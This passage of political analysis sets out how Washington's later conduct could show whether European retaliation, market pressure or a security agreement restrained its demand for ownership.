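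Washington's later behaviour could also help show what restrained it. If European retaliation did, Washington should be more likely to renew its demand when European governments are divided. If the markets did, it should be more likely to renew the demand when markets are calm, however united Europe is. If it was satisfied with a security agreement, it should drop the demand for ownership once it has one, even if Europe is divided and markets are calm.
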